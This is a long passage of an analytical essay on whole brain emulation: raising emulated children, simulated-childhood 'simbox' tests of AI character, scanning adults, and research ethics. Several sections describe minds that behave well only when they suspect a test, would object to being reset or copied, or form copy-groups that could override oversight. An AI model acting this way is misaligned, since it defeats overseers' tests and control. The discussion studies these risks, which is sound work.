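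Builders of an emulation would have a real advantage over builders of other brain-like systems, because they would only have to copy the social drives, not understand them well enough to write them into a program. But an emulation with a good cortex and a faulty hypothalamus might talk normally and care about nobody. Byrnes looks for the social drives in studies of neuropeptide receptors, but present brain models mostly leave neuropeptides out.

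How easily a copy could go wrong depends partly on how many separate inborn social drives people have. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes guesses about 30 and thinks Cannell, a programmer who writes about brains and AI, would say about five. If builders had an independent 95% chance of getting each drive right, they would get all five right 77% of the time but all 30 only 21% of the time. The errors would not actually be independent, because one missing chemical could affect several drives at once.

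Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about where ambition comes from. Byrnes thinks the desire for status is inborn, while Cannell thinks children learn it. In Cannell's view, children discover that their parents' beliefs affect what happens to them, and they try to influence those beliefs much as they earlier learned to control their limbs. If Byrnes is right, builders might one day turn the desire for status down, but if Cannell is right, any child who learns well will probably want influence over other people, and no single setting would remove that.

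Rearing matters on either view. Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) suggests that drives and experience may connect through a process it calls correlation-guided proxy matching. An old part of the brain has a crude inborn detector, for example one that responds to three dark blobs arranged roughly like a face, while the cortex slowly learns a much better idea of what a person is. Because the two are often active at the same time, the brain links them, and the inborn feeling becomes attached to real people. Cannell thinks this has to happen during a limited period and can go wrong if early life is too unusual, as when a chick imprints on the wrong object. If so, an emulated baby whose carers appeared as odd cartoon figures might attach its affection to the wrong things. This is a hypothesis about how drives work, and nobody has tested it on an emulation.

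Byrnes doubts that a good childhood would permanently fix an adult's values. Parents often shape a child's behaviour at home, but then the child moves to a distant city and finds that other habits suit them better. Byrnes therefore starts from a model in which inborn drives and the adult world determine how a mind turns out, and childhood matters little. He qualifies this model because people from different cultures have lasting differences in what they consider a good life. A fast mind might also do something irreversible, or edit itself, before adult experience had corrected what it learned as a child.

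Human carers would slow down a fast childhood, since 5,000 hours of live conversation take about 30 weeks however fast the emulation runs. Teams that skipped the conversation would finish far sooner. Byrnes suggests that a young mind could learn mostly by watching sped-up videos, perhaps with labels that make it admire some characters and not others. This might teach an older child about customs, but it seems a poor way to raise an emulated baby. The carried kittens learned little from all they saw, and a video can't respond when a baby cries. Choosing whom a child admires would also manipulate it more directly than parents can.

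The weakest part of the argument is the claim that ordinary values would be safe. Cannell first proposed raising human-like AI in virtual worlds in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010). One reader replied that most people are friendly only to those about as powerful as themselves, citing abusive police officers and how seldom adults take children seriously. An emulation that could copy itself and run a thousand times faster than people would have few equals in power. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives speed and copying as the two reasons emulations might become very powerful.

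Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, answers that a hundred clones of somebody would not suddenly understand nuclear physics, that running them would cost a lot, and that nobody could stay motivated to plot forever. It is right that copying people would not make them more intelligent, but a hundred copies at a thousand times human speed would do 100,000 years of work in a year, and much power comes from having many workers. Restarting from a saved copy could also renew their motivation. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, describes emulations saving themselves when they are most productive and returning to that state when they feel different.

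Copying also weakens a safeguard that human societies rely on, which is that abusing power often requires several people to agree. Suppose ten officials must all agree before anyone can abuse some power, and each has a 10% chance of being willing. The chance that all ten agree is one in ten billion if they decide independently, but one in ten if they are copies of one official and always decide alike. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects competition to favour groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, though their unity could also help solve problems that need worldwide cooperation.

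A faithful emulation with a good upbringing would probably become a decent adult, but not a controllable one. Ordinary values include wanting a say in one's own life, so the emulation would probably object to being owned, reset or copied without consent. Raising an emulation this way treats the child better than the other approaches do, but for the same reason it gives the operators less control.

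### Keeping a mind ignorant or immature

An operator who wanted more control might try to keep the emulation from growing up. One reader of Cannell's 2010 post wanted the simulated minds "kept dumb", which turned out to mean no smarter than people. A much more extreme version of the idea is to keep the emulation ignorant, isolated and immature so that it will do as it is told. A mind that knows nothing of the outside world can't plan to affect it. If it has met only its operators, it will depend on them, and if it never matures, it won't form aims that conflict with theirs.

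To obey an instruction, a mind has to work out what the speaker means, remember it and resist distractions. Neglect in Romania's institutions often damaged these abilities, and it made many children too friendly with strangers, which is the opposite of loyalty. Isolation doesn't reliably make a mind loyal to whoever isolates it either, since Harlow's monkeys mostly withdrew and even a recording could sway the McGill students.

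A more careful operator could give the child one devoted carer, a rich nursery and plenty of conversation, and withhold only knowledge of the outside world. None of the deprivation studies shows that this would harm the child. But a healthy child who is attached to a carer normally starts to disagree with them while growing up. To keep the child obedient, the operator would then have to change the brain or keep resetting it, and the obedience would come from those measures rather than the upbringing.

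Ignorance can also look like loyalty for a long time. An employee who has never heard of other jobs looks as loyal as one who would turn down a better job, but stays only until somebody mentions them. Suppose that on each subjective day an emulation has a one in a thousand chance of learning something that reveals its situation. The chance that it still doesn't know after n days is 0.999<sup>n</sup>, or about 37% after 1,000 days. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through those 1,000 days in one calendar day. Once it found out, it would have a good reason to resent its operators and very little practice at judging what to do about it.

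Withholding a few dangerous subjects is more sensible than keeping an emulation broadly ignorant. Most people grow up well without learning how to make weapons, so an emulated child probably could too. This limits the harm the emulation could do, but it doesn't show what it would do if it learned those subjects later. Broad ignorance would make the emulation less useful, and few operators would pay to run a worker who couldn't learn the job. Deliberately stunting a mind would also wrong it, but keeping it ignorant would probably fail even for an operator who didn't care about that.

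### A simulated childhood as a test

Cannell proposes keeping a mind ignorant for another reason, to find out what it is like before anyone relies on it. People show their character when they gain power and don't think anyone is checking. In a simulated world, a young mind could gain power without endangering anybody outside. If it didn't know about the test, it would have no reason to pretend, so its behaviour would show what it valued. Developers could then use only the kinds of mind that behaved well.

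The 2010 version was a community of AIs who would believe they were human, as in a large virtual *Truman Show*. Operators could pause and rewind the AIs' world and read the AIs' thoughts as text. By 2022 Cannell was calling such a world a "simbox", short for simulation sandbox. It could be as simple as a text adventure or as rich as a fantasy world in which magic stands in for technology. Typically, someone comes of age, acquires great powers, and then destroys the world or saves it. Developers would run many such lives and score each design on its abilities and on how much its minds help others.

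The test would have to continue into adulthood. Cannell expects young minds to seek knowledge, resources and influence at first, because these are useful for almost any goal, and to start caring about other people's goals as they mature. He considers that change difficult to get right, so good behavior at age seven would be very weak evidence of how an emulation would behave as an adult.

It would also work only on a mind that had grown up in the simulation. A scanned adult would know about computers and would probably suspect a test from the start. Even a child scanned at six would remember another home. That leaves grown emulations and very early scans, which are also the hardest to build accurately.

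Suppose a trustworthy mind would pass a test 95% of the time, and an untrustworthy one that didn't suspect it was being tested would pass 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the mind is trustworthy by 4.75. If the untrustworthy mind knew about the test and passed 90% of the time, the factor would fall to about 1.06, and the test would be nearly worthless.

Religion could spoil the result in the same way. A mind that expects a god to reward good behaviour has a selfish reason to behave well. Cannell wants worlds where people don't believe in divine judgement, or believe that gods judge them on something unrelated to kindness. He concedes that human history makes belief in divine judgement look hard to avoid. In 2010 he considered the opposite, a world with an openly real god who promised heaven and threatened hell. That might have made the minds behave better, but nobody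 could have told whether they were acting from kindness or self-interest.

Several readers of the 2010 post thought the deception would fail. One compared it to ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant adult manipulator. Cannell replied that the adult knows the children exist, whereas his simulated minds would never have heard of a world outside theirs. He also argued that a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE would lack the ideas to even suspect a simulation, and would most likely have become a farmer. His reply is fairly strong for an emulation that thinks at a human level and speed, but weaker for a large community with thousands of subjective years to share observations.

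Even if the deception were perfect, the results would be hard to apply to the real world. If 300 simulated lives ended without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate 300 lives would pass without a disaster about 5% of the time. That estimate holds only for the simulated world. A young wizard faces different temptations from an emulation that can copy itself. Making the simulation more realistic would improve the test but also give the mind more clues to the deception. Byrnes thinks such tests could add evidence but doubts they would be enough, because a mind keeps learning after it enters the real world.

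After a successful test, the developers would have to decide which mind to use. They could release the one that passed, but it would then discover that people had staged its childhood, watched its private thoughts and allowed griefs they could have prevented. It might forgive them or conclude that they lie whenever it suits them, and nobody has evidence about which is more likely. Alternatively, the developers could raise a new mind of the same design in the real world and never deceive it. Cannell mostly has this option in mind, since the aim is to test designs rather than individuals. But the test relies on the assumption that childhood shapes a mind, and the new mind would have a different childhood, so it might not behave like the one that passed.

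Developers could avoid the dilemma by telling the child early that its world is virtual and that people are following its progress. They would learn less about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, but they would not destroy its trust. Cannell also wants to reduce or fake suffering where possible and to archive every mind of moral worth so that someone can revive it later. He estimates that the electricity to run a human-like mind will eventually cost about $10 a year, assuming it needs no more power than a brain. These measures would make the test less cruel, but the minds would still not have agreed to it.

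### Scanning an adult of known character

Scanning an adult would avoid having to predict how a child will turn out. Friends and colleagues may have known the donor for decades, so if the scan preserves the donor's character, the developers would know roughly what kind of person to expect. Salamon calls emulations a relatively known quantity with human values, and Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes them as "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

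However, a donor's record only shows how someone behaved during a human life, with one body, normal speed, friends who could object and laws that applied to them. An emulation might lose all of these within hours. Small errors in the copied brain's plasticity might also leave its character intact at first but change it over the following years. Salamon adds that emulated researchers could try out variations on themselves and that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Human values also have downsides, which Salamon's talk illustrated with a picture of marching soldiers.

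Most of these objections apply at least as strongly to an emulated child, who would have the same powers and no record at all. So an adult with a long history of using power well is still a better bet than a new mind, provided the scan is accurate. An adult can also consent beforehand, which no child or fetus can do.

Salamon describes how operators could go further by repeatedly restarting the same person, testing each run and giving the emulation carefully limited roles. The talk compares this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which guards might be watching at any time. Restarting could make an emulation very predictable for the first few hours, because the operators would have seen those hours many times. It would reveal much less about what the person would do after a month, and an adult who knew about the restarts could behave well in case each run was a test. Salamon says that moral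 objections might rule the system out. Someone who agreed to be scanned would not necessarily have agreed to spend their whole existence being monitored through the same few hours.

Good character also doesn't stop somebody else from stealing the emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risk depends heavily on whether defenders or attackers have the advantage in computer security. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. A thief could threaten or deceive a copy of a kind and cooperative person, and restart it whenever it refused. Its kindness might make it easier to exploit. Anyone who relied on the donor's character would therefore need to protect the computers as carefully as anyone else.

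### Whether emulation would make advanced AI safer

Interest in known character comes largely from a hope that trustworthy emulations could arrive before AGI and help make it safe. Salamon gives an example in which one side in a race is four years ahead. If its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before the other side caught up. The example depends on that speed, because at the speed of the Fudan simulation, 1/120 of real time, four years would give them about 12 subjective days.

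Salamon doesn't think a world of emulations would be stable, because emulated researchers could also build AGI sooner. Emulations would provide useful extra time only if they used it for safety. Eckersley and Sandberg thought early emulation would be safer, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They were less confident that scanning brains before anyone fully understood them would also be safer, since there would then be more emulations at the start. Processors have become much faster since 2014, so some of the benefit of early emulation has probably gone.

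About thirty researchers discussed the strategy at the 2023 workshop near Oxford. Foresight Institute lists three conditions for the strategy to work: AGI must not arrive very soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a lot, and the effort must not create other serious risks. Participants hoped that emulations could supervise AI systems or help solve the problem of aligning them. They also worried that learning how human thought works would speed up AI development.

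Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports a more reassuring conclusion from Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg, that emulation research may not help AI research very much. Engineers could in principle copy a brain's structure without understanding how it thinks. Critics argued in 2025 and 2026 that emulation research would help, because researchers would learn to copy useful parts of the brain long before they could copy a whole person, and AI companies would use those parts. A project that filled gaps in its data with machine learning would also produce a less human and therefore less predictable mind.

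Both sides may be right about different kinds of research. An AI company would learn little about how to build a mind from a better microscope for mapping synapses. But an emulation that learns needs accurate rules for how synapses change, and those rules are probably what an AI company would most like to know. Projects that aim to raise an emulated child therefore carry more of this risk than projects that only map brains. How much the risk matters depends on how far AI advances without help from neuroscience, and it has already advanced a long way.

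That progress is also the main reason to doubt that emulations will arrive in time. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. More than three years later, the Allen Institute still puts a human emulation a few decades away. Cannell told the same workshop that emulation would have to cost no more than AGI to make economic sense. AGI might speed up the research enormously, but somebody would still have to preserve, slice and image a real brain, and careful builders would try the process on mice first. Emulations would then arrive after the period when people had hoped they would help.

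Emulated children would come later still, because somebody would also have to model their development and raise them.

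## Using emulations to study development

Emulation would let researchers run an experiment that is impossible with real children. They could save the state of one young emulated brain, start two copies from it, raise them differently and compare the results.

### Raising the same child twice

The studies of deaf children couldn't show whether words like "think", grammar or conversation helps children most to understand other people's beliefs. Researchers could try to separate the three by saving an emulated child at 18 months and starting two copies in identical nurseries. One copy's carers would talk about what people think and want, while the other's would talk just as much but only about what people do. Both copies would take a false-belief test at four. A third copy could hear the word "think" only in short sentences such as "Let me think", which would help to separate the effect of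 the word from that of the grammar.

The carers would have to match too. If a patient carer raised one copy and a tired one raised the other, the experiment would partly compare carers. Emulated carers could be copied along with the child, although they would know what they were supposed to avoid saying.

Copying greatly reduces the number of children needed. Suppose the talk raises test scores by half a standard deviation, which on an IQ scale would be 7.5 points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With two groups of unrelated children, the number needed in each group is

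n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> / d<sup>2</sup>

where d is the effect in standard deviations. For d = 0.5 this gives about 63 per group, or 126 children. With copies, researchers compare each child with its own copy, so whatever the two have in common cancels out. If the copies' scores have a correlation of r, the number of pairs needed is

n = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> / d<sup>2</sup>

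At r = 0.9, an exact calculation shows that the study would need nine pairs. The formula gives 6.3 because it slightly underestimates the number needed for such small samples. At r = 0.5, the same study would need 32 pairs.

Nobody knows what r would be. Two copies would diverge even in identical nurseries, because small differences in neural activity grow and chance events can have lasting effects. A toddler who trips over a cat, for example, may avoid cats for a year. Researchers could measure this divergence by raising some pairs of copies under the same conditions.

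Saved copies would also help researchers study how the timing of better care affects development. The Bucharest trial did not randomize the age at which foster care began. Researchers could save the state of one emulated child every three months and move a copy from each save to a better home, but someone would first have to raise that child in a bad home.

### Many copies of one brain are still one person

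Seven pairs are enough only if every child responds to the talk in the same way. Suppose the benefit averages half a standard deviation but varies between children with a standard deviation of 0.5. About one child in six would then gain nothing or do worse. If the researchers happened to scan such a child, even a thousand pairs of copies would show no benefit from talking about thoughts, because adding pairs only makes the estimate for that one child more precise.

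To learn about children in general, they need many starting brains. With k starting brains and m pairs of copies from each, the variance of the estimated average effect is

V = τ<sup>2</sup> / k + 2 × (1 − r) / (k × m)

where τ is how much the benefit varies between children, and r is how closely copies would match if it didn't vary. Extra copies shrink only the second term. With τ = 0.5 and r = 0.9, one pair from each of 15 brains would be enough, which means 30 childhoods. With ten pairs from each brain, the researchers would still need nine brains, and 180 childhoods. They would have saved six scans by creating 150 more children.

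So the best design takes many brains and copies each once, but brains would be the hardest part to get. Destructive scanning requires the brains of children who have died and whose parents agreed, and these children might have been ill for much of their lives. Fifteen of them would be a poor sample of children in general.

### Whether a simulated childhood resembles a real one

Even a perfect sample would be useless if emulated children did not develop as real ones do. In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues examine a similar plan to study computer-generated people in order to learn about real ones. They argue that virtual people would have to match real people in five respects: how their minds choose actions, what they sense and can do, their evolutionary and personal history, their society and culture, and the institutions around them. They think nobody can currently show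 a match in any of the five.

Kugele and colleagues' example for the first is a nineteenth-century pocket watch. A few lines of code can draw three hands that turn at the right speeds. The drawing looks like the watch, but it keeps running when nobody winds it, and nobody could use it to find out what happens when the hairspring is tighter. Kugele and colleagues are criticising characters that imitate people's outward behaviour, whereas an emulation would copy the mechanisms that produce it. An accurate emulation would therefore escape this objection, though the digital sphinx shows that realistic behaviour wouldn't prove an emulation accurate.

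The other four apply to emulations almost unchanged. Kugele and colleagues cite a survey of 82 roboticists, many of whom saw a large gap between simulators and the real world. Human skin has four kinds of receptor for pressure and stretching, while most virtual worlds offer little besides pictures. Culture is even harder to simulate. Children learn how close to stand to a stranger without anyone stating a rule. People in a crowd are also less likely to help someone than a person who is alone, and a nursery with one child and three carers has no crowds in which this could happen.

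A closed community can also shape people strongly. Kugele and colleagues describe Bennington, a small, isolated American college where students from conservative families became liberal, and many stayed liberal for decades. A virtual nursery would be far more isolated than a campus, so a study of how children form opinions there might mostly measure the opinions of a few carers.

Researchers already use animals as imperfect stand-ins for people, with mixed results. According to Kugele and colleagues, fewer than 8% of promising cancer treatments from animal studies have succeeded in people, and one drug caused catastrophic organ failure in people at a five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in animals. An emulated child would have a human brain but, unlike a mouse, would lack a complete body and a real world to live in. Kugele and colleagues would rather build simple artificial creatures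 and judge them by how well they meet their own needs. This is a sensible way to study minds in general, but it can't show how many carers a human baby needs.

Comparing copies avoids some of these problems. If crude vision lowers both children's scores by ten points, the difference between their scores stays the same. The comparison fails when a fault changes the effect being studied. If the builders left out the neuropeptides that make comfort soothing, a neglected copy and a well-loved one might grow up equally indifferent to people, and the researchers would conclude that love makes no difference. They should therefore be especially suspicious of finding no effect.

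Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose checking an emulation with a large set of tests, from the timing of its neural spikes to its memory, language and understanding of other people. The emulation should match the original, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic. They consider such tests necessary but not sufficient. They suggest testing right after the upload, because being uploaded could change someone's personality and goals, which would confuse the comparison.

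That would work poorly for a child. A donor who died at two never took a reading test at ten, so researchers would have no score to compare with the emulation's. They could only make comparisons at the group level, checking whether emulated children learned to walk, talk and understand false beliefs at the usual ages, with the usual variation. They could also repeat a whole childhood with smaller time steps in the software. Linssen and Koene note that steps that are too long can make neurons fire in unison when they shouldn't. If an effect of upbringing disappeared when the steps were halved, it probably came from the software.

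Covering an emulated infant's eye to see whether that eye loses its sight would be a more convincing test, but researchers would have to injure a child to learn whether the emulation was realistic enough for the injury to matter. They would almost certainly try animals first.

### Virtual laboratory animals and the principle of analogy

Some people hope that emulated mice could replace real ones in laboratories. In a talk reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, pointed out that creating accurate virtual animals will probably require experiments on real animals first. The virtual animals might then suffer too.

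*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties" as the animal or person it copies, and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). If researchers may not pinch a rat's tail without a reason, they should not do so to an emulated rat either. The same applies to people, so an emulated infant would be entitled to an infant's protection from the first time anyone ran it.

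The principle is a precaution and doesn't claim that software can feel. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg expects no agreement or easy proof on that question and recommends a "better safe than sorry" approach. He also argues that pinching the simulated tail expresses "the same cruel impulse", which would be a reason against it even if the mouse felt nothing. The principle still allows experiments. Researchers could give an emulated mouse perfect painkillers by leaving out the signals that correspond to pain.

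Sandberg told Ars Technica, in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, that an emulation should be treated like the animal it emulates "absent countervailing evidence". The clearest such evidence would be electrical activity that looks nothing like the real animal's. Activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation was unconscious, although he found that case more worrying.

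The moral status of small models is harder to judge. Sandberg once switched off an office computer, realised that he was deleting a neural network, and wondered whether he had killed something. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was stepping on. He was more concerned about CyberChild, a simulated infant created by the scientist Rodney Cotterill. It had only 21 neurons in each brain region, but many regions, connected in a fairly complex way. Sandberg discussed simulated animals and infants together in a book chapter, *Being Nice to Software Animals and Babies* (2014).

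### Objections from people who doubt that software can feel

Some critics think the principle protects things that can't be hurt. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that consciousness might depend on the brain's particular hardware, such as the way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If so, a program could copy every connection in a brain and still feel nothing. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a related view that consciousness is a biological phenomenon, and that each way a system differs from living things is a reason to doubt it is conscious. An emulation has a brain's organisation but no metabolism, so on this view its consciousness would be uncertain at best.

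In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson suggests that emulations' moral status could differ from ours even if nobody settles whether they are conscious. The argument depends partly on whether anyone can copy and predict them perfectly, which might be possible with software but not with a living brain. If there is a backup, deleting an emulation could therefore be less serious than killing a person. The argument applies much less to pain, because a backup doesn't relieve the pain of the copy that is hurting.

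In the LessWrong thread *Ethics of brain emulation*, readers of a draft of Sandberg's paper complained that it never defined suffering. One replied that the standard medical definition of pain calls it an unpleasant experience, which means little to anyone who has never had one. Doctors treat pain anyway, but they can rely on patients having brains like their own, so the complaint is still fair for software.

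The possibility that emulated animals can suffer matters even if we doubt it, because they would be so easy to copy. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that emulated mice can suffer as real ones do. If a laboratory replaces each real mouse with 1,000 emulated ones and treats them the same way, the expected amount of suffering rises a hundredfold. The change would reduce expected suffering only if the chance that emulated mice can suffer were below 0.1%.

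### Objections that the principle allows too much

Treating an emulated mouse like a real mouse is a low standard if real mice are treated badly. Ars Technica notes that even strict laboratories place few limits on what researchers do to invertebrates, so an emulated fly would get almost no protection under this standard. The standard would also carry over any mistakes people make about animals.

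The exception for countervailing evidence is a bigger problem. It works well for a model whose activity is nothing like a brain's, but early emulations will probably be partly accurate. An emulated infant with abnormal brain activity might be unconscious, or it might be conscious and in a terrible state that no real infant has ever been in. Sandberg himself thinks software might experience something worse than suffering. If researchers took every abnormality as a sign that the emulation was unconscious, the most badly damaged minds would be the first to lose protection. It would be safer to treat abnormal activity as a reason to pause the emulation and investigate.

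Analogy with animals also gives little guidance on copies, because animals don't have any. *Replication Ethics* (2017) asks how much moral weight each of several emulations of one brain should get, and connects the question to the value people place on diversity. The copied-sibling experiment is designed to give the copies different lives, and one copy's happy childhood doesn't make up for the other's loneliness. The experiment therefore couldn't be excused by arguing that two identical copies having identical experiences count as little more than one.

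### Metzinger's argument against early conscious minds

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, thinks researchers should not take these risks. In a passage that io9 quotes, he asks readers to imagine a request for money to genetically engineer infants with cognitive and emotional deficits so that scientists can study their development. He argues that any ethics committee would be appalled, but that the first conscious machines could be just like those infants, because early versions of complicated things have faults. The machines would experience their own deficits, and they would have no political lobby or representative on the committee.

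If each attempt to emulate an infant had a 10% chance of producing a healthy one, a team should expect nine failures before its first success. Some failures would show within seconds, and the team could stop those emulations. Others, such as an inability to become attached to anyone, might take years of subjective time to appear.

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Researchers would refine the ban as they learned more. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, had already offered a working concept of suffering with four conditions. A being has to be conscious, have a sense of itself, be in a state that feels bad, and be unable to experience that state as a mere representation in its brain. A builder could in principle prevent suffering by removing any one of these conditions,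 but a faithful emulation of a child would probably meet all four.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's call for a ban, as he formulated it, is unsound because it rests on a category error. The paper disputes his prediction that conscious artefacts would cause an explosion of human-like suffering. This objection is weaker against emulations than against machines with new designs, because builders of emulations would copy the brain processes that make humans suffer.

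Sandberg thinks people can build minds morally if they are careful, for instance by blocking pain, providing a good quality of life, and starting with simple animals. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) likewise presents insect emulation as an early chance to work out ethical guidelines, before somebody dismisses a human emulation as nonhuman and uses it in painful experiments. Sandberg also thinks that reasoning alone will never settle whether software can suffer, and that people will have to build a human emulation and ask it. A newborn couldn't answer, which is one reason to begin with a willing adult.

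Blocking pain may be harder than it sounds. Edelman, in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), examines how pain regulates behaviour and doubts that anything could do the same job without suffering. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly because they never learn caution from it. A virtual body is easy to repair, so an emulated child might survive without pain, but it would grow up differently from other children. The more suffering researchers removed, the less they could learn about ordinary children. If they also removed fear and loneliness, for example, they could no longer study the effects of neglect.

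Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that a complete ban would give up the possible benefits of emulation and might encourage a black market with less scrupulous builders. These are real drawbacks, but Metzinger's objection is very strong against emulating infants. Researchers could learn a great deal from adult volunteers first, and they have no scientific need to start with the people least able to say that something is wrong.

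### Who could agree to the experiment

An adult can agree to a scan and to particular experiments on the resulting emulation. The emulation would remember agreeing, but it should be able to change its mind because it would have to live with the decision. Sandberg raises the case of an emulation that volunteers for a painful or even lethal experiment, knowing that the operators will delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. Current research ethics would forbid this, because it rules out some procedures even for volunteers. The restored emulation also could not tell the operators whether the experiment had been bearable, because it would remember only volunteering.

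An adult's consent is of little use for studying childhood. Adults could agree to have their own critical periods reopened, but they can't consent on behalf of another person who would live through an emulated infancy.

If a child has died, the parents could decide whether to donate the brain. But donating tissue is different from permitting experiments on a conscious child, and grieving parents might agree to almost anything that seemed to bring their child back. They might also expect to raise the child themselves, and would then have to watch researchers give one copy a worse life than the other. A grown emulation might have no parents. Its legal guardian could be the company that built it, which would then be deciding whether its own experiment should go ahead.

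Nobody can consent to being created, and this matters to Chomanski because emulations would be so vulnerable to whoever controlled their software. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on the condition that a man called Balthasar gets a hidden device that can change the child's personality or kill it. Accepting would be fine if everyone always acted justly, and wrong if everyone were cruel. Chomanski thinks that in the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions can stop Balthasar from abusing his power.

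Ordinary parents also create children without asking them, but they usually intend to give the child a good life. In a copied-sibling experiment, researchers might create a child to give it the worse of two upbringings. They could ask for its agreement as it grew older, and let it leave the study. They should not rely on its later approval, because a child raised to be compliant may approve of anything.

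### What the present rules cover

Rules for research on children assume that a child can't give full consent. In the United States, federal rules generally require a parent's permission and the agreement of any child old enough to give it. A review board can approve more than minimal risk if the child may benefit directly, or if the extra risk is slight and the study should produce vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. Studies above minimal risk that meet neither condition need a special government review. The trial in Bucharest added foster care in a city where children would otherwise have stayed in institutions, which is very different from depriving children in order to study the effects.

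Rules for animal research allow much more harm. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes the British system, which requires licences for the institution, the researchers and every project on living vertebrates or cephalopods (such as octopuses). Each project's harms and benefits must also be assessed. Researchers must follow the "Three Rs": replace animals where possible, reduce their number, and refine procedures to cause less suffering. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act leaves out the rats and mice used most in research, as Chomanski points out, though committees at many institutions oversee work on all vertebrates.

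| | Research on children | Research on animals | Research on emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | A parent, and the child if old enough | Nobody | No rule |
| Serious harm without benefit to the subject | Almost never allowed | Allowed if the expected benefits justify it | No rule |
| Who checks | A review board | A licensing authority or committee | Nobody is required to |

These rules don't mention emulations. The American rules on human subjects protect a "living individual" and the British rules protect living animals, so both probably exclude software. The Three Rs could make things worse, because a laboratory that switched from real mice to emulated ones would appear to have replaced its animals, and the law would encourage it to move its harshest experiments to unprotected subjects.

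A commenter on *The stakes of AI moral status* notes that Idaho and Utah have already barred artificial intelligences from legal personhood. Whether those bans cover emulations would depend on how a court read the definition of artificial intelligence. Either state could still protect emulations used in research, since laboratory animals have some protection without being legal persons.

The simplest reform would be to send these experiments to existing review boards. The philosopher John Basl has warned that researchers on artificial consciousness are less likely to consider their subjects' welfare because nobody oversees them. Chomanski doubts that boards would solve the problem, since there is little solid evidence of how well they protect people now. For emulated animals, which can't complain or hire a lawyer, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.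 An emulated toddler would be in the same position. The two measures would work better together, because a board can stop an experiment before it starts, and the prospect of damages gives outsiders a reason to look for experiments that no board reviewed.

An ethics board that applied the rules for children to emulated children would probably reject any study that covered an infant's eye or left a child without a familiar carer. It might approve a comparison of two good nurseries, if earlier work had shown that emulated children could live well. Even the study of talk about thoughts would be a difficult case, because one child would spend more than two years without hearing anyone mention what people think or want. The board could instead ask the researchers to compare ordinary conversation with extra talk about thoughts. The difference between the copies would then be smaller, and if the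 effect were half as large, the study would need four times as many pairs to detect it.

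## What is owed to an immature or stunted emulation

Sandberg's principle of analogy would give an emulated infant the same protection as a real one, as a precaution. People owe the infant this protection for its own sake only if it is a moral patient, meaning a being that counts morally in its own right. *The Interests of Digital Minds* illustrates the idea with a dog and a pile of pebbles. Kicking the dog harms the dog even if its owner doesn't mind, but kicking over the pebbles can wrong only their owner. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral patient and why some moral patients have stronger claims than others.

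### Accounts of moral standing

Utilitarians think a being matters morally because it can feel pleasure or pain, however simple its thoughts are. *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022) bases moral status on interests and stresses the difference between consciousness and sentience. An emulation that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious without being sentient, and it is hard to see what would be good or bad for it.

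Kantian philosophers look for higher mental abilities. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) gives examples such as making autonomous choices and seeing oneself as someone with long-term interests.

Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) describes two further views. Shelly Kagan thinks a baby's potential gives it a higher moral standing than its present abilities would. Mary Anne Warren held that relationships can also raise a being's standing, so babies and pets matter more because of their ties to people.

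The table applies these views to three emulations: an accurate copy of a newborn, a 40-year-old whose operators have kept it at the mental level of a six-year-old, and a faulty early version whose thoughts are incoherent.

| Basis of standing | Emulated newborn | Adult kept childlike | Incoherent early version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Full, if it feels as a baby does | Full, if it feels as a child does | Unclear |
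| Higher mental abilities | Little or none | Some | None |
| Potential | High | High, if only its operators hold it back | Doubtful |
| Relationships | Depends on its carers | Depends on its carers | Probably weak |

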